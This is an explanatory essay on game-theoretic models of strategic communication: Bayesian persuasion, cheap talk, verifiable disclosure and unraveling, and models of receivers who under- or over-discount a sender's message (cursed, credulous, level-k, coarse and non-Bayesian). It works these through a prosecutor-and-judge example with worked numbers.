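# Do people discount strategic senders as Bayesian receivers would?

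## What a Bayesian receiver does with an interested sender's message

Communication is strategic when the speaker has a stake in what the listener does next. A car salesman, a surgeon who recommends an operation she would perform herself, and a lobbyist who hands a study to a minister all know things the listener would like to know, and each gains more from one decision than from another. Game theorists have modelled such exchanges for more than forty years, mostly assuming that listeners understand the speaker's incentives and allow for them correctly. Whether people actually do this is an empirical question that matters for advertising, medicine, financial advice and, more recently, conversational AI systems, whose makers may gain from what users buy or believe.

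The sender chooses what to communicate, and the receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The receiver wants to know the state of the world, for instance whether a car is sound. Her prior is her belief before the message arrives, and her posterior is her belief afterwards. The sender's signalling policy is the rule that gives the probability of each message, including silence, in each state. A salesman who praises every sound car and half of the unsound ones has a signalling policy, even if he has never thought of it as one. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, describes such a rule as the statistical relationship between truth and data. The receiver cannot see this relationship in a single message because it holds across many cases.

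A sophisticated receiver knows the sender's signalling policy and applies Bayes' rule, weighting each state by how probable the message would have been in that state. She has to notice that the sender wants something, know or work out his policy, draw the right inference from what he says or leaves out, and then act on it. A credulous receiver takes the message literally. A cursed receiver falls between the two, neglecting, wholly or partly, how the sender's choice of message depends on what he knows.

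### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard illustration comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, and both start with a prior of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge values a just verdict at 1 and an unjust one at 0, so she convicts when her posterior reaches 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Before he learns anything, he designs an investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The judge sees the design, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

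If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he designs an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts the guilty 30%. He can do better with an investigation that comes out "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. In effect he says "guilty" whenever the defendant is guilty and, with probability 3/7, when he is innocent. After hearing "guilty", the judge reasons:

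P(guilty | "guilty") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the other 40. So the judge convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

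She discounts the message nonetheless. To discount is to move one's belief less than the message's literal content would warrant, because of the sender's motive. Taken literally, "guilty" would raise her belief from 0.3 to 1, but it rises only to 0.5. The prosecutor has chosen his rate of false accusation so that the discounted message is just strong enough to convict. A higher rate would push her posterior below 0.5 and he would lose every case, while a lower rate would win him fewer convictions.

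The result barely depends on the judge being exactly indifferent at 0.5 and breaking the tie in the prosecutor's favour. If the false accusation rate is 0.42 instead of 3/7 (about 0.43), her posterior is 0.505, she strictly prefers to convict, and the conviction rate is still 59.4%. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, show that this robustness is typical when there are finitely many states and actions, but they also construct an exception. In it, the judge can convict with either a life sentence or a death sentence and regards the two as equally good, while the prosecutor prefers acquittal to execution. If the judge breaks ties against the prosecutor, the prosecutor does best to reveal nothing.

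Now average the judge's beliefs over all the cases. She holds 0.5 in 60% of them and 0 in the other 40%:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

This average equals her prior, as it would with any other numbers. Her posterior after a message, multiplied by the probability of that message, is the probability that the defendant is guilty and she hears that message. Summing these products over every message the prosecutor might send gives the overall probability that the defendant is guilty, which is her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior "Bayes plausible". They also prove the converse, that for every such distribution, some signalling policy produces it.

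The averaging property means that a sender cannot raise a sophisticated receiver's belief on average. If one message makes the judge more convinced of guilt, another must make her less convinced. The prosecutor gains only because the second kind of message leaves him no worse off, since she was going to acquit anyway. If the penalty rose in proportion to the judge's belief, he would have nothing to gain from any investigation.

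There is also a limit on how often the prosecutor can win a conviction. If the judge convicts when her posterior is at least t, and her posteriors average 0.3, she can convict in at most 0.3/t of cases. At t = 0.5 the limit is 60%, which the prosecutor attains. If she required 0.9, no investigation could lead her to convict in more than a third of cases.

The prosecutor cannot make the judge worse off on average than if she had heard nothing. A judge who ignores him and acquits everyone reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. A judge who listens convicts 60 people, 30 of them correctly, and acquits 40, all correctly, so she is also right in 70 cases, and the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the information.

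### When the judge has the policy wrong

These protections all depend on the judge knowing the 3/7. Suppose first that she is credulous. She believes 1 after "guilty" and 0 after "innocent", and since she hears "guilty" in 60% of cases, her beliefs average 0.6, twice the true rate of guilt. Her verdicts are still the same as a sophisticated judge's, because both convict on "guilty", so you could not tell the two apart here from their actions alone. But if the stakes changed so that a judge needed a belief of 0.9 to convict, the credulous judge would still convict 60% of defendants, while the sophisticated one would convict nobody. A prosecutor who realises that the judge is credulous also has no reason to stop at 3/7. He can say "guilty" every time and convict all 100 defendants, of whom 70 are innocent.

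A judge can fail more subtly if she knows that the prosecutor sometimes accuses the innocent but thinks he accuses only 1/7 of them. Her posterior after "guilty" is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. She applies Bayes' rule correctly, and her beliefs seem calibrated to her, because she expects to hear "guilty" in 40% of cases and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, which is the prior. But she actually hears it in 60% of cases, so her beliefs average 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

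| How often the judge thinks innocent defendants draw "guilty" | Her belief after "guilty" | Her average belief over all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never (the credulous judge) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1/7 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 3/7 (the true rate) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5/7 | 0.375 | 0.225 |

The judge who assumes 1/7 could discover her mistake by counting the messages she receives over many cases, because "guilty" comes up 50% more often than she expects. A receiver who meets the sender only once can't make this check.

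Too much suspicion is also a mistake, though it does no harm in this example. The judge who believes the prosecutor accuses 5/7 of the innocent acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. The sophisticated judge is right in the same number, because this prosecutor's messages don't make her decisions any more accurate. If he actually accused only 1/7 of the innocent, a judge who convicted on "guilty" would be right in 90 cases, while the over-suspicious judge, ignoring useful information, would still be right in only 70.

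### Commitment, cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

How a receiver could learn the sender's policy depends on the rules under which the sender communicates. Theorists have concentrated on three sets of rules.

The prosecutor commits to a signalling policy before he learns the state. In the order Kamenica's review gives, the sender picks the policy, the receiver observes the choice, chance determines the state and then the message, and the receiver updates and acts. The receiver needs to know only the prior and the policy. A Bayesian would use the sender's motive only as evidence about a policy she could not see. Here the receiver knows the 3/7, so the prosecutor's motive does not change her calculation, and Kamenica and Gentzkow call the setting "effectively nonstrategic".

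Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption of commitment, which seems strong. American prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*. Medical researchers who want to publish in the major journals must register a trial before they enrol anyone. A school can adopt a coarse grading scale and announce it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior, so the model gives an upper bound on the sender's gain even when the sender cannot commit.

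In cheap talk, the sender makes no commitment and can send any message, true or false, without penalty. Suppose the prosecutor first learns the truth and then says whatever he likes. He says "guilty" in every case. The judge knows that he would, so she learns nothing from it, her posterior stays at 0.3, and she acquits all 100. Because he is free to lie, the prosecutor loses all 60 convictions he won under commitment.

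When the conflict of interest is milder, the sender can still convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium, where each party does the best it can given what the other does, the sender divides the range of possible states into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A client wants her action to match the state, her adviser wants it to be 0.1 higher, and each loses by the square of the distance from what they want. If the client believed exact figures, an adviser who knew that the state was 0.5 would report 0.6. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would add 0.2, and so on without end, so exact reports cannot be sustained in equilibrium. But the adviser can credibly say "low" when the state is below 0.3 and "high"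 otherwise, and the client responds with 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. When the state is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants an action of 0.4, which is halfway between the client's two responses, so he has no reason to prefer either word. He prefers "low" below that boundary and "high" above it, so he has no incentive to misreport. With a bias of 0.1, no equilibrium has more than two intervals, and with a bias of 0.25 or more, the adviser cannot convey any information.

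Unlike the judge, the cheap-talk receiver cannot see the sender's policy and has to deduce it from his incentives. To do this, she must know the direction and size of his bias, not just that he has one. They must also share an understanding of where "low" ends and "high" begins.

In verifiable disclosure, the sender may withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a monopolist who has a strong incentive to mislead his customers because he will never see them again, and concluded that he cannot mislead rational buyers about quality. This argument is called unraveling. In Grossman's example, the seller knows how many apples are in a box, which can hold anywhere from 0 to 100. He may print the number on the box, print something vague but true such as "at least three apples", or print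 nothing.

Assume for simplicity that all the numbers are equally likely, and suppose that buyers treat an unlabelled box as an average one, with 50 apples.

1. Every seller with more than 50 apples loses money by staying silent, so he labels his box.
2. Unlabelled boxes now hold between 0 and 50 apples, 25 on average. Buyers who understand this pay for 25.
3. Now every seller with more than 25 apples does better to label, and the average unlabelled box falls to between 12 and 13.
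4. The same thing happens at 12, at 6, at 3 and at 1, until the only seller with nothing to gain from a label is the one whose box is empty.

A buyer who thinks this through assumes an unlabelled box is empty. She reads "at least six apples" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. In Grossman's words, buyers expect quality to be "the poorest possible consistent with his disclosure". The seller therefore gains nothing by withholding information from such buyers.

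Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and stated that it presupposes, in effect, that the buyer can check the claim "I have reported everything I know". He also showed that when the buyer has time for only a few of the many facts available, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the least favourable one reported. This inference is milder than assuming the worst, and probably closer to what someone reading an advertisement can infer.

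A receiver of verifiable disclosures must know that the sender has the evidence, that he can show it at no cost and cannot fake it, and which states he would want to reveal. She doesn't need to estimate the sender's policy, and in the simple case she doesn't need a prior either, because she assumes the worst state consistent with what he discloses. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, list the obstacles to full disclosure that earlier theorists identified: doubt about whether the sender has any evidence, disclosure costs, and naive receivers. They add a case in which the ranking of states from worst to best fails. A shopper who proves to a monopolist exactly how much she would pay will be charged that amount, so she gains nothing from full disclosure, and her silence need not mean the worst. Even in settings closer to Grossman's, experimenters typically find that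 unraveling is incomplete.

Applied to the same courtroom, the three sets of rules give very different results.

| Rules | What the sender can do | What the receiver must know | Convictions per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Choose a policy in advance, in the receiver's sight | The prior and the policy | 60 |
| Verifiable disclosure | Withhold evidence, but not falsify it | That he has the evidence, that showing it is free and faking it impossible, and which states he likes to reveal | 30 |
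| Cheap talk | Say anything, after learning the state | The prior, the direction and size of his bias, and the meaning of the words | 0 |

The 30 in the middle row comes from unraveling. A prosecutor who has proof of guilt shows it, so the judge infers innocence when the prosecutor shows none.

Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, built an experiment that contains all three games as special cases. The sender publicly chooses a policy and may privately revise it after learning the state. The experimenters set and announce the probability that the message comes from the original policy. If that probability is zero, the game is cheap talk when the sender can lie and disclosure when messages are verifiable. If it is one, the game is the prosecutor's. A higher probability means more commitment, which should give receivers more information when senders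 can lie and less when they cannot. Subjects' behaviour changed in the predicted direction in both cases, but not by the predicted amounts.

### Two benchmarks for the right belief

To compare receivers across experiments one needs a common measure of how far they correct. The correction share is the fraction of the distance from the naive belief to the correct belief that they cover:

correction share = (naive belief − belief held) / (naive belief − correct belief)

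For the judge who hears "guilty", the naive belief is 1 and the correct belief is 0.5. A credulous judge, who believes 1, scores 0. A judge who assumes a lie rate of 1/7 ends at 0.75 and scores 0.5, because she has moved half the distance from the naive belief to the correct one. A sophisticated judge, who reaches 0.5, scores 1. An over-suspicious judge, who ends at 0.375, scores 1.25, and any score above 1 indicates over-discounting. When the sender is silent, there is no literal content to believe, so the naive belief is the prior.

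The correction share is a nonstandard statistic, calculated with simple arithmetic from averages that experimenters publish. It becomes erratic when the naive and correct beliefs are close together. An average of 0.5 may mean that everyone corrects halfway, or that half the receivers correct fully and the rest not at all. It also can't be used to tell whether receivers missed the motive, misjudged the policy or got the inference wrong.

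The larger difficulty is that a "correct" belief can be defined in two defensible ways. The equilibrium benchmark is the belief that would be correct if senders played as theory predicts, and the empirical benchmark is the belief that is correct given what the senders in the data did. The two differ whenever senders depart from theory, as they do in experiments. Lizzeri and colleagues, in line with earlier experiments, found that senders without commitment reveal more than theory predicts when they are free to lie and less when they can only withhold information. With strong commitment the pattern reversed, partly because some senders behaved as though they had no commitment power.

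In equilibrium, the prosecutor who can say anything always says "guilty", and the correct belief on hearing it is 0.3. If real prosecutors dislike lying and accuse only 1/7 of the innocent, the correct belief is 0.75. A judge who holds that belief has a correction share of 0.36 against the equilibrium benchmark, which makes her look gullible, but exactly 1 against the empirical benchmark. She reaches the right verdict in 90 cases out of 100, while a judge who follows the theory exactly acquits everyone and is right in 70.

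The same reasoning applies to silence. If some sellers fail to label decent boxes, so that unlabelled boxes hold 20 apples on average, a buyer who guesses 20 is right. A buyer who assumes an unlabelled box is empty has over-discounted, with a correction share of 50/30, or about 1.7.

The equilibrium benchmark also need not be unique, so a receiver who departs from one equilibrium can still match another. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that models without commitment commonly allow "babbling" equilibria, in which the receiver ignores the message because it carries no information, and the sender has no reason to make it informative because the receiver ignores it. *Non-Uniqueness of Equilibria in One-Shot Games of Strategic Communication* proves that Crawford and Sobel's game can have several informative equilibria that divide the states into the same number of intervals.

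The empirical benchmark is therefore better for judging how well receivers protect their own interests, and the equilibrium benchmark is better for testing the whole theory, including how senders behave. But a good score on the empirical benchmark shows only that a receiver did well against the senders she faced. The trusting judge does well among prosecutors who seldom lie. If they notice that she convicts whenever they say "guilty", they have an incentive to say it more often, and her 0.75 will then be wrong even though she has changed nothing.

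## Formal models of receivers who correct too little or in the wrong way

A judge who is wrong about how often the prosecutor accuses innocent people can end up too trusting or too suspicious, by any amount. To predict her mistakes, or how a sender will respond to them, you need a theory of what she wrongly believes about the sender's policy, or of how she draws the wrong inference when she knows the policy. Economists have proposed several such theories, and some predict opposite errors from the same message.

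### Cursed equilibrium

The best-known theory grew out of work on auctions. Capen and his co-authors noticed in 1971 that the winner of an oil lease tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the oil (recounted in Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023, *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*). A bidder who thought about her rivals would realise that she wins only when their estimates are lower than hers, and she would bid less. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, turned this "winner's curse" into a general model. Players in the model know how often others take each action and neglect only how those actions depend on what the others know.

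The parameter χ (chi) measures the neglect on a scale from 0 to 1. A cursed receiver thinks that with probability χ the sender sends each message at its overall frequency, whatever the state, and that otherwise the sender follows his true policy.

Take the original prosecutor, who accuses 3/7 of the innocent and so says "guilty" in 60% of cases. A judge with χ = 0.5 believes that a guilty defendant draws "guilty" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, and an innocent one with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 3/7 = 0.514. She then applies Bayes' rule to these wrong numbers:

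P(guilty | "guilty") = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.514) = 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4

The sophisticated judge reaches 0.5 and the prior is 0.3, so the cursed judge has stopped halfway between them. This holds in general, because the overall frequency of the message appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

belief = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × Bayesian posterior

Fong and colleagues point out that this formula can be read in two ways. The receiver may be wrong about the policy but update correctly given what she believes it to be, or she may know the true policy but update too little. Her beliefs are the same either way, but an experimenter who told her the true policy would correct them only in the first case.

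A cursed judge will also find it hard to discover her error. Counting messages won't help her, because she expects to hear "guilty" in 60% of cases, and she does. Her beliefs, 0.4 after "guilty" and 0.15 after "innocent", average to the prior of 0.3 across cases, as a Bayesian's would. To catch the mistake, she would have to learn which defendants were really guilty and compare that with what the prosecutor said about each.

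### A cursed receiver and a silent sender

Suppose that instead of a box of apples, the sender in Grossman's disclosure game has a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The receiver wants to guess the number correctly, and the sender wants her guess to be as high as possible. If receivers are sophisticated, every sender shows his number, except perhaps the one who has a 1.

Now let χ be 0.5, and suppose that senders who hold a 1 or a 2 keep quiet. The true average behind silence is 1.5, and the prior average is 3. A number that the sender shows is proof, so the cursed rule matters only when he is silent. The receiver then guesses

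0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

A sender with a 2 would get a guess of 2 by showing it, so he does better by withholding it. A sender with a 3 still prefers to show it. No sender wants to change what he is doing, so the unraveling stops two steps from the bottom.

For any other χ, the guess after silence is 3χ + 1.5(1 − χ), or 1.5 + 1.5χ. This exceeds 2 when χ is above 1/3, so the sender with a 2 gains by hiding it only if the receiver neglects more than a third of the link between silence and bad news. When χ is below 1/3, her neglect benefits only the sender with a 1, who has no reason to disclose anyway.

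Full disclosure is still an equilibrium when χ is between 1/3 and 1/2. If receivers expect only the 1s to be silent, they guess 3χ + 1 × (1 − χ), or 1 + 2χ, which exceeds 2 only when χ is above 1/2. Partial disclosure is also an equilibrium in this range, so equally cursed receivers could see full disclosure in one market and partial disclosure in another, depending on what people there expect.

The correction share in this game is 1 − χ, here 0.5. The receiver guesses 3, 4 and 5 correctly when the sender discloses them, but guesses 2.25 in the two silent cases because she corrects for silence only half as much as a Bayesian would. Her guesses therefore average 3.3, although the numbers average 3. Senders gain on average, which they could not do against a Bayesian.

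### A cursed judge

Under the same formula, the prosecutor does worse than he would with a Bayesian judge. A judge with χ = 0.5 and a prior of 0.3 convicts only if 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × q is at least 0.5, where q is the Bayesian posterior. So q must be at least 0.7, and the prosecutor can win at most 0.3/0.7 of his cases, or about 43%. To win that many, he has to reduce the share of innocent defendants he falsely accuses from 3/7 to 9/49, or about 18%.

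| χ | Bayesian posterior the judge needs before she convicts | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 53 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 43 | 87 |
| 5/7 | 1.00 | 30 | 100 |
| Above 5/7 | Out of reach | 0 | 70 |

Up to a point, the judge's mistake helps her, because a prosecutor who knows she is hard to convince has to give her better evidence. Past 5/7, even a perfect investigation would leave her belief in guilt below 0.5, so she acquits everyone.

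Senkov and Kerman (2024), in *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, found a similar benefit from a different error. In their example, a company wants to build a factory only if it will be profitable, and it hires a consultant who cares only whether the factory is sustainable. Profitable projects are more often sustainable than unprofitable ones, but the company treats the two qualities as unrelated. It therefore underestimates how many projects are both, and a recommendation to build persuades it less. To compensate, the consultant recommends 93% of the profitable but unsustainable projects, compared with the 50% she would recommend to a rational company. The company makes the right decision 64.3% of the time, compared with 60% if it were rational, and the consultant gets the decision she wants 90.7% of the time instead of 95%. With other priors, the same error can hurt the company. Senkov and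 Kerman prove that the error helps exactly when it makes the receiver underestimate the probability of states in which the two parties' interests agree.

The calculation for the judge applies cursedness to a case it doesn't strictly cover. Eyster and Rabin's players misread the link between what someone knows and what he does, but Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor orders his forensic tests before he knows anything, so a strictly cursed judge would read the results correctly. The figures in the table instead fit a prosecutor who learns the truth and then says what his announced policy requires, or a judge who updates too little on all evidence.

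### Two opposite errors called "naive"

After hearing "guilty" from the original prosecutor, the credulous judge puts the probability of guilt at 1, the sophisticated judge at 0.5, the half-cursed judge at 0.4 and the fully cursed judge at 0.3. The credulous judge over-reacts because she ignores the sender's motive. The cursed judges under-react because they see too little connection between the message and the truth. The half-cursed judge's correction share is 1.2, which makes her look slightly too suspicious, although the same χ gave a share of 0.5 in the disclosure game and made her look gullible.

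Economists often call both credulous and fully cursed receivers "naive". When the sender stays silent in the disclosure game, both receivers stay at the prior and guess 3, so you can tell them apart only when the sender says something. If he says "5" and could be lying, the credulous receiver guesses 5, while the fully cursed receiver still guesses 3.

"Naive" has other meanings too. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, define a "naive belief" as the one a receiver would hold if she thought the sender had disclosed every experiment he ran. They have in mind drug companies, which must report some trials but may run others and conceal the bad results. A doctor with this naive belief reads each published trial correctly but wrongly assumes that no others were run. The receiver in their model, however, is Bayesian and suspects that the sender is hiding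 something. Senkov and Kerman's "naive" company makes a different mistake, about how the facts themselves are related. So if an experiment finds that 40% of subjects are naive, readers need to know which error it measured to interpret the result.

### Credulous receivers

*Naive Audience and Communication Bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) makes some receivers in Crawford and Sobel's game credulous. *Credulity, Lies, and Costly Talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) develops the idea for states with no upper limit.

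Go back to the adviser who wants his client's action to be 0.1 higher than she does. Let the state be any number at all, and suppose that a share q of clients do exactly what he says. The rest know his policy and subtract his exaggeration, k. If he adds x to the truth, credulous clients end up x − 0.1 above his ideal, and sophisticated clients x − k − 0.1 above it. His losses are quadratic, so he does best where the weighted average of the two gaps is zero:

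q(x − 0.1) + (1 − q)(x − k − 0.1) = 0

In equilibrium the sophisticated clients correctly estimate his exaggeration, so x = k, and the equation gives k = 0.1/q. He exaggerates by 0.2 if half the clients are credulous and by 1 if a tenth are.

The adviser exaggerates more when fewer clients are credulous, so each credulous client makes a larger error. Sophisticated clients can now infer the exact state from his report, which they could not do when everyone was sophisticated. He doesn't exaggerate further because credulous clients would then overshoot even his own ideal. Because their credulity makes lying harmful to him, his figures have a fixed meaning that sophisticated clients can decode. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani show that the same pattern arises when misreporting itself makes the adviser worse off, even without credulous clients.

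The adviser doesn't really profit from this exaggeration. When a tenth of his clients are credulous, they act on a number that is 1 too high, though he wanted them to act on one only 0.1 too high. But he can't go back to honesty, because his sophisticated clients would subtract 1 from an honest figure. If the scale has a top, as in Crawford and Sobel's game, he also can't exaggerate enough when the state is high. Advisers with high states then cluster on the highest messages, so even sophisticated clients can't tell those states apart.

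An experimenter can detect credulity by changing the sender's bias and telling the receiver about it. A credulous receiver's action still moves one for one with the message, while a sophisticated receiver subtracts more when the bias is larger. In a mixed population, actions should fall into two clusters, and the average action should be too high. Cursed receivers' actions would form one cluster that moves less than one for one with the message, whichever way the sender is biased.

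### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models assume that people reason only a step or two through the endless chain in which an adviser exaggerates, the client discounts the advice, the adviser exaggerates more to compensate, and so on. Nagel's (1995) *Unraveling in Guessing Games* provided much of the early support for this idea. Groups picked numbers between 0 and 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won a prize. Many choices clustered near 33 and 22, the results of multiplying 50 by two-thirds once and twice, whereas in equilibrium everyone picks 0.

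Level-k models of communication usually start with an honest level-0 adviser and a level-0 client who believes him. A level-1 adviser expects to be believed, so he adds 0.1, and a level-1 client subtracts 0.1. At level 2, the adviser adds 0.2 and the client subtracts 0.2. Each reasons correctly about the opponent they assume they face, but the real opponent may be different. To exploit such a client, the adviser has to guess her level correctly and stay one step ahead of her.

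In the disclosure game, a level-k receiver performs the first k rounds of unraveling. If senders stay silent when indifferent, her guess after silence is 3 at level 0, 2 at level 1, 1.5 at level 2 and 1 at level 3. A group of receivers at different levels could average 2.25, the same as a group with χ = 0.5, so average guesses won't distinguish the theories. Individual guesses might, because level-k guesses cluster at particular values.

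Over-correction can also help distinguish level-k receivers from cursed ones. Suppose a level-1 adviser knows that the state is 0.5 and reports 0.6. A level-2 client acts on 0.4, subtracting 0.2 to correct for an exaggeration of 0.1, so her correction share is 2. A cursed receiver never over-corrects for silence. One could also ask receivers to predict what senders will do. A level-k receiver predicts the sender's behavior wrongly but reasons correctly from her prediction, so she should stop making mistakes once she is told the sender's true policy.

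### Coarse thinking

Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2008), in *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion*, proposed that people group situations into categories and interpret a message the same way in every situation within a category. One of their examples is a shampoo whose makers truthfully advertised that it contained silk, though a company spokesman conceded that silk does nothing for hair. "Silky" is informative praise for hair, and buyers applied that favorable meaning to the shampoo, where it was uninformative.

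Suppose the judge hears equally often from the prosecutor, who accuses 3/7 of innocent defendants, and from a forensic laboratory that never accuses an innocent one. If she puts both in the category "official findings", she assumes that each accuses innocent defendants at the average rate, 3/14. After hearing "guilty", she therefore believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/14) = 0.67. This is too high if the accusation came from the prosecutor, when the correct probability is 0.5, and too low if it came from the laboratory, when the correct probability is 1.

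The prosecutor can exploit the laboratory's reputation. The judge keeps convicting as long as the average rate is no more than 3/7, so the prosecutor can raise his own rate to 6/7 and get 90 defendants out of 100 convicted. He therefore benefits from looking as much like a laboratory as possible. Mullainathan and his co-authors call this second technique framing. The persuader adds information that is useless in itself but changes which category the audience puts him in.

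An experimenter could test for coarse thinking by keeping a sender's policy and incentives fixed and changing only the other senders the receiver hears from. For example, if the same judge heard from more honest laboratories, a coarse thinker would trust the prosecutor more, while cursed, credulous and level-k receivers would not change their beliefs. Coarse thinking is also unusual in predicting that people discount honest sources because they resemble dishonest ones.

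### Non-Bayesian persuasion

De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, studied how a sender should design his policy for a receiver who updates wrongly. They found that Kamenica and Gentzkow's method still works for a large class of errors. For these errors, the receiver's belief is a fixed distortion of the correct posterior, so two messages that warrant the same belief always produce the same belief. The sender can then work out what the receiver will do at each correct posterior and solve his problem as if she were a Bayesian with unusual preferences. This is why the cursed judge, who convicts at a belief of 0.5, needs a correct posterior of 0.7 to convict.

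The distortion can also make the judge easier to persuade. Suppose she partly neglects the base rate and replaces the prior odds of guilt (0.3/0.7, or 0.43) with their square root, 0.65. She then convicts as long as the prosecutor accuses no more than 65% of the innocent. Out of 100 cases, he gets 76 convictions, 46 of them wrong. She therefore reaches the right verdict in 54 cases, against 70 if she had ignored him. The half-cursed judge, by contrast, gains from listening. De Clippel and Zhang examine when persuasion harms the receiver for the whole class.

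| Judge | Belief after "guilty" when the correct belief is 0.50 | Her average belief over all cases | Most convictions the prosecutor can get per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 1.00 | 0.60 | 100 |
| Coarse, with an honest laboratory in the same category | 0.67 | 0.40 | 90 |
| Half neglects the base rate | 0.60 | 0.36 | 76 |
| Sophisticated | 0.50 | 0.30 | 60 |
| Half cursed | 0.40 | 0.30 | 43 |
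| Fully cursed | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

(A level-k judge has no row, because she errs only about policies she has to guess, and this one is in plain sight.)

Several of these rows could fit a single belief of 0.6 with slightly different parameters, so an experimenter has to vary the prior or the policy to tell them apart. Changing the prior while keeping the policy fixed isolates base-rate neglect. To test the whole class, the experimenter can write two policies that differ in wording and lie rate but have the same correct posterior after the damning message. Any receiver in the class believes the two messages equally, whereas a credulous receiver falls outside the class because she believes whichever message is worded more strongly.

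### Does the curse lift once the message has arrived?

Eyster and Rabin saw a weakness in their model, which was built for games in which everyone moves at once. A bidder in such a game must imagine what her rivals' bids would reveal, whereas a receiver sees the sender's message. In *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, Cohen and Li (2022) quote Eyster and Rabin's statement that "observing actions seems likely to induce more strategic sophistication" and illustrate it with a trading game from Eyster and Rabin's 2005 paper.

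Two traders each decide whether to accept a bet, which goes ahead only if both accept. There are three equally likely states. The first trader wins 3 in state A, wins 1 in state B and loses 3 in state C, and the second trader gets the opposite. The first trader knows only whether the state is C, and the second knows only whether it is A. Suppose the second trader knows that the state is B or C. The first trader accepts in B and refuses in C, so if the bet goes ahead, the state is B and she loses 1. If she is fully cursed, she believes that he accepts half the time regardless of the state, so she values the bet at ¼ × 3 − ¼ × 1 = 0.5 and accepts.

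Cursed equilibrium predicts the same mistake even if the first trader moves first and the second trader sees him accept, because it doesn't account for the order of moves. Yet seeing him accept seems to make it much easier for her to think "he wouldn't have done that in state C".

Cohen and Li instead assume that people draw correct conclusions from what they have observed and neglect only what they would learn from events that are still hypothetical, so in the sequential game their second trader refuses the bet. They support the distinction with an experiment by Ngangoué and Weizsäcker, in which the price of an asset reflected an earlier trader's information. Some subjects had to place an order before they knew the price, and others saw the price first. Among the trades where neglecting that information would mislead a subject, 37% fitted the naive pattern when the price was unknown and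 19% when it was visible.

Fong, Lin and Palfrey extended the model differently. Their receiver applies the χ formula afresh at every stage, starting from her belief at the stage before. She therefore under-reacts even to messages she has already seen, but her belief approaches the correct one if they keep coming. *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) describes a broadcaster who gains only by telling the truth and who announces twice that the state is good. With a prior of 0.5 and χ = 0.5, a listener puts the probability that the state is good at 0.75 after the first announcement and 0.875 after the second, although the repetition adds no information. Cohen and Li's listener puts it at 1 after the first announcement.

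The same comparison includes a game in which the message is a threat. A challenger, who is equally likely to be strong or weak, threatens a target or does nothing. If the target concedes, she loses 1. If she escalates, a strong challenger attacks and she loses 2, while a weak one backs down and she gains 1. In the standard equilibrium, weak challengers bluff half the time. In Fong and colleagues' version, the target takes threats less seriously as χ rises, so weak challengers gain less from bluffing. Once χ passes about 0.45, they stop bluffing, and the target escalates against every threat even though each one now comes from a strong challenger. She then loses 2 each time, when she would have lost only 1 by conceding.

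In Cohen and Li's version, the target reads the threat correctly but mispredicts whether the challenger will later attack, because she neglects how that decision depends on his strength. Even at full cursedness, weak challengers bluff about 19% of the time.

The two versions therefore disagree about whether a receiver misreads the sender's message. Fong and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, where everyone sees every move, no value of Cohen and Li's parameter makes a player misread another player's past moves. In a simple signalling game, Cohen and Li's version makes the sender cursed instead, because he fails to see that the receiver will respond to his choice of message. Fong and colleagues also show that merely giving the receiver's actions different names after different messages can make this error vanish, which is an awkward property for a theory of human reasoning.

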